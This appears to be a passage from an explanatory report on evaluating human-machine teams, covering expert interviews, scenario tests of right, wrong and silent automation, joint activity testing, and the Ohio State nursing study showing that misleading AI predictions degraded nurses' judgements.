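A design team can't test every possible message, so it first has to find out which ones people need. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experts in each role, for about 90 minutes each. The interviewer asks about specific events, such as a time when the expert was confused about what a system was doing, because general questions tend to produce textbook answers.

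The team then sorts the answers under the guide's themes and turns them into requirements. An Army interviewee, for example, did not want the software to alert the whole staff to a change in orders that affected only one section. That answer could become the requirement "The software shall send a change that affects only the intelligence section to that section." The team can test it by sending such a change and recording who receives an alert.

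Once a prototype exists, the team can run what the guide calls a heuristic evaluation, asking users how well the system supports each theme. McDermott and colleagues tried this with Advanced IMPACT, the prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles. Users liked a progress bar that showed what the software was working on when they called up a play. The researchers first used a written questionnaire, but the answers became shorter and less useful as it went on, so they now recommend an interview. A heuristic evaluation is an easy way to discover that a message is missing, but it can't show whether adding the message would improve anyone's decisions.

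To test whether the communication helps the human and machine together, the team needs scenarios in which the automation is right, wrong, outside its competence or silent. The team could test the ground vehicle in all four.

| Automation | What happens | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The bridge is missing and the vehicle reports it | The operator sends another vehicle in time |
| Wrong | The vehicle reports a missing bridge, but the bridge is intact | The operator checks a drone's picture and keeps the route |
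| Outside its competence | Snow hides the road, and the vehicle reports that it can't judge the route | The operator checks the route or chooses another |
| Silent | The bridge is missing and no message arrives | The operator notices that the vehicle has stopped, then recovers the schedule |

A second group of operators should run each scenario with a vehicle that drives the same way but never sends messages. Without that group, the team can't tell whether the messages helped. The comparison matters most in the silent scenario, because operators who have received accurate messages all morning may have stopped watching the vehicle.

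This means the test needs many participants. Suppose that 90 per cent of operators without messages notice the stopped vehicle within a minute, but only 70 per cent of those who have come to rely on messages do. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level requires about 60 people in each group. With ten in each, nine and seven would notice on average, a gap that chance could easily produce. Repeating the failure with the same people wouldn't help, because they would expect it the second time.

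### Finding where performance collapses

The four scenarios test different kinds of automation behaviour, but each could be easy or hard. Joint activity testing, which researchers at Ohio State University began developing in 2020, also varies the difficulty. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes it as measuring how people and machine perform together as the challenge increases, so that testers can anticipate situations they didn't include. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* presents it as a way to anticipate brittleness in critical scenarios.

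Suppose a team tests two route-planning aids on storms of increasing difficulty. The table shows the percentage of good routes that pilots choose.

| Difficulty | No aid | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 98 | 88 |
| 2 | 75 | 96 | 84 |
| 3 | 70 | 94 | 78 |
| 4 | 65 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 | 60 | 22 | 68 |
| Average | 70 | 78 | 78 |

The two aids have the same average, and both appear to be better than no aid. But in the hardest storms, pilots do much worse with Aid A than with no aid. If the test had stopped at level 4, Aid A would have averaged 92 and Aid B about 80, and the team would probably have chosen Aid A.

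*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) applied this approach to software that helps nurses recognise emergencies. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

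According to an AI Frontiers article by the same researchers, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The researchers measured how well participants' level of concern separated emergencies from other cases. If participants without AI rated their concern 3 points higher for emergencies on average, doing 100 per cent worse would eliminate that gap. Doing 120 per cent worse would mean they were more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

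An average could hide this, as a rough calculation shows. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60 per cent and a loss of 108 per cent. If the AI were at its best in 90 per cent of cases and at its most misleading in the other 10 per cent, the average would be a gain of about 43 per cent (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). The average would stay positive until more than a third of the predictions were badly misleading.

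The highlighted data were meant to help people recognise a bad prediction, but adding them made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect they had. This result is worse for explanations than those of most of the transparency experiments. One possible reason is that the red bar gave a complete answer, while participants had to work out what the highlighted data implied.

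The researchers also want a machine to show how its model of the world is wrong, even when it has not detected the error. It could list the data it used, as with unforeseen omissions, but the nursing experiment suggests that such a list will help little when a recommendation is displayed much more prominently.

The study had 462 participants, far more than the 20 to 30 in the laboratory's usual projects. But only 12 were licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced nurses in general would respond. The participants also judged records on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can examine the patient or ask a colleague. The study is strong evidence that a wrong prediction can mislead people who would otherwise have judged the case correctly, but weaker evidence about how often this harms patients.

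The researchers warn that correcting the software only for the cases that caused a collapse can introduce new weaknesses, and that no test will find them all. A team should therefore retest with cases it didn't use during the redesign, and check whether people now recover better when the automation fails.

### From the simulator to daily work

Few studies follow people and machines in real work. IDA's *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) noted that the US Department of Defense had never put systems designed to work as human-machine teams through its test and evaluation process. Medicine has more field research, but *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that can take actions in nursing, found only 13 reports that met its criteria, two of which evaluated nurses and AI in live work. None of the 13 established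 a lasting benefit to patients, and the review found no study of what happens after an AI-related error.

One of the better field tests evaluated a simpler kind of software. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, which calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Nurses often watch a patient more closely before the vital signs clearly deteriorate, and the score lets the rest of the care team see this. Researchers tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups of patients to receive the system or not. Sarah Rossetti, the first author, credits it with faster interventions and more lives saved.

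CONCERN conveys the nurses' own judgement, whereas the predictions in the Ohio State experiment competed with it. CONCERN may therefore be less likely to mislead nurses, but a trial that compares overall outcomes can't confirm this. Researchers would have to check whether staff noticed when a patient's score was wrong.

Most laboratory tests also leave out how people's use of a system changes over time. The drone teams worked together for one day, and the nursing participants saw ten cases each. After six months with the same monitor, a nurse may have learned which of its scores to doubt, or may have stopped checking them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for studies in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.
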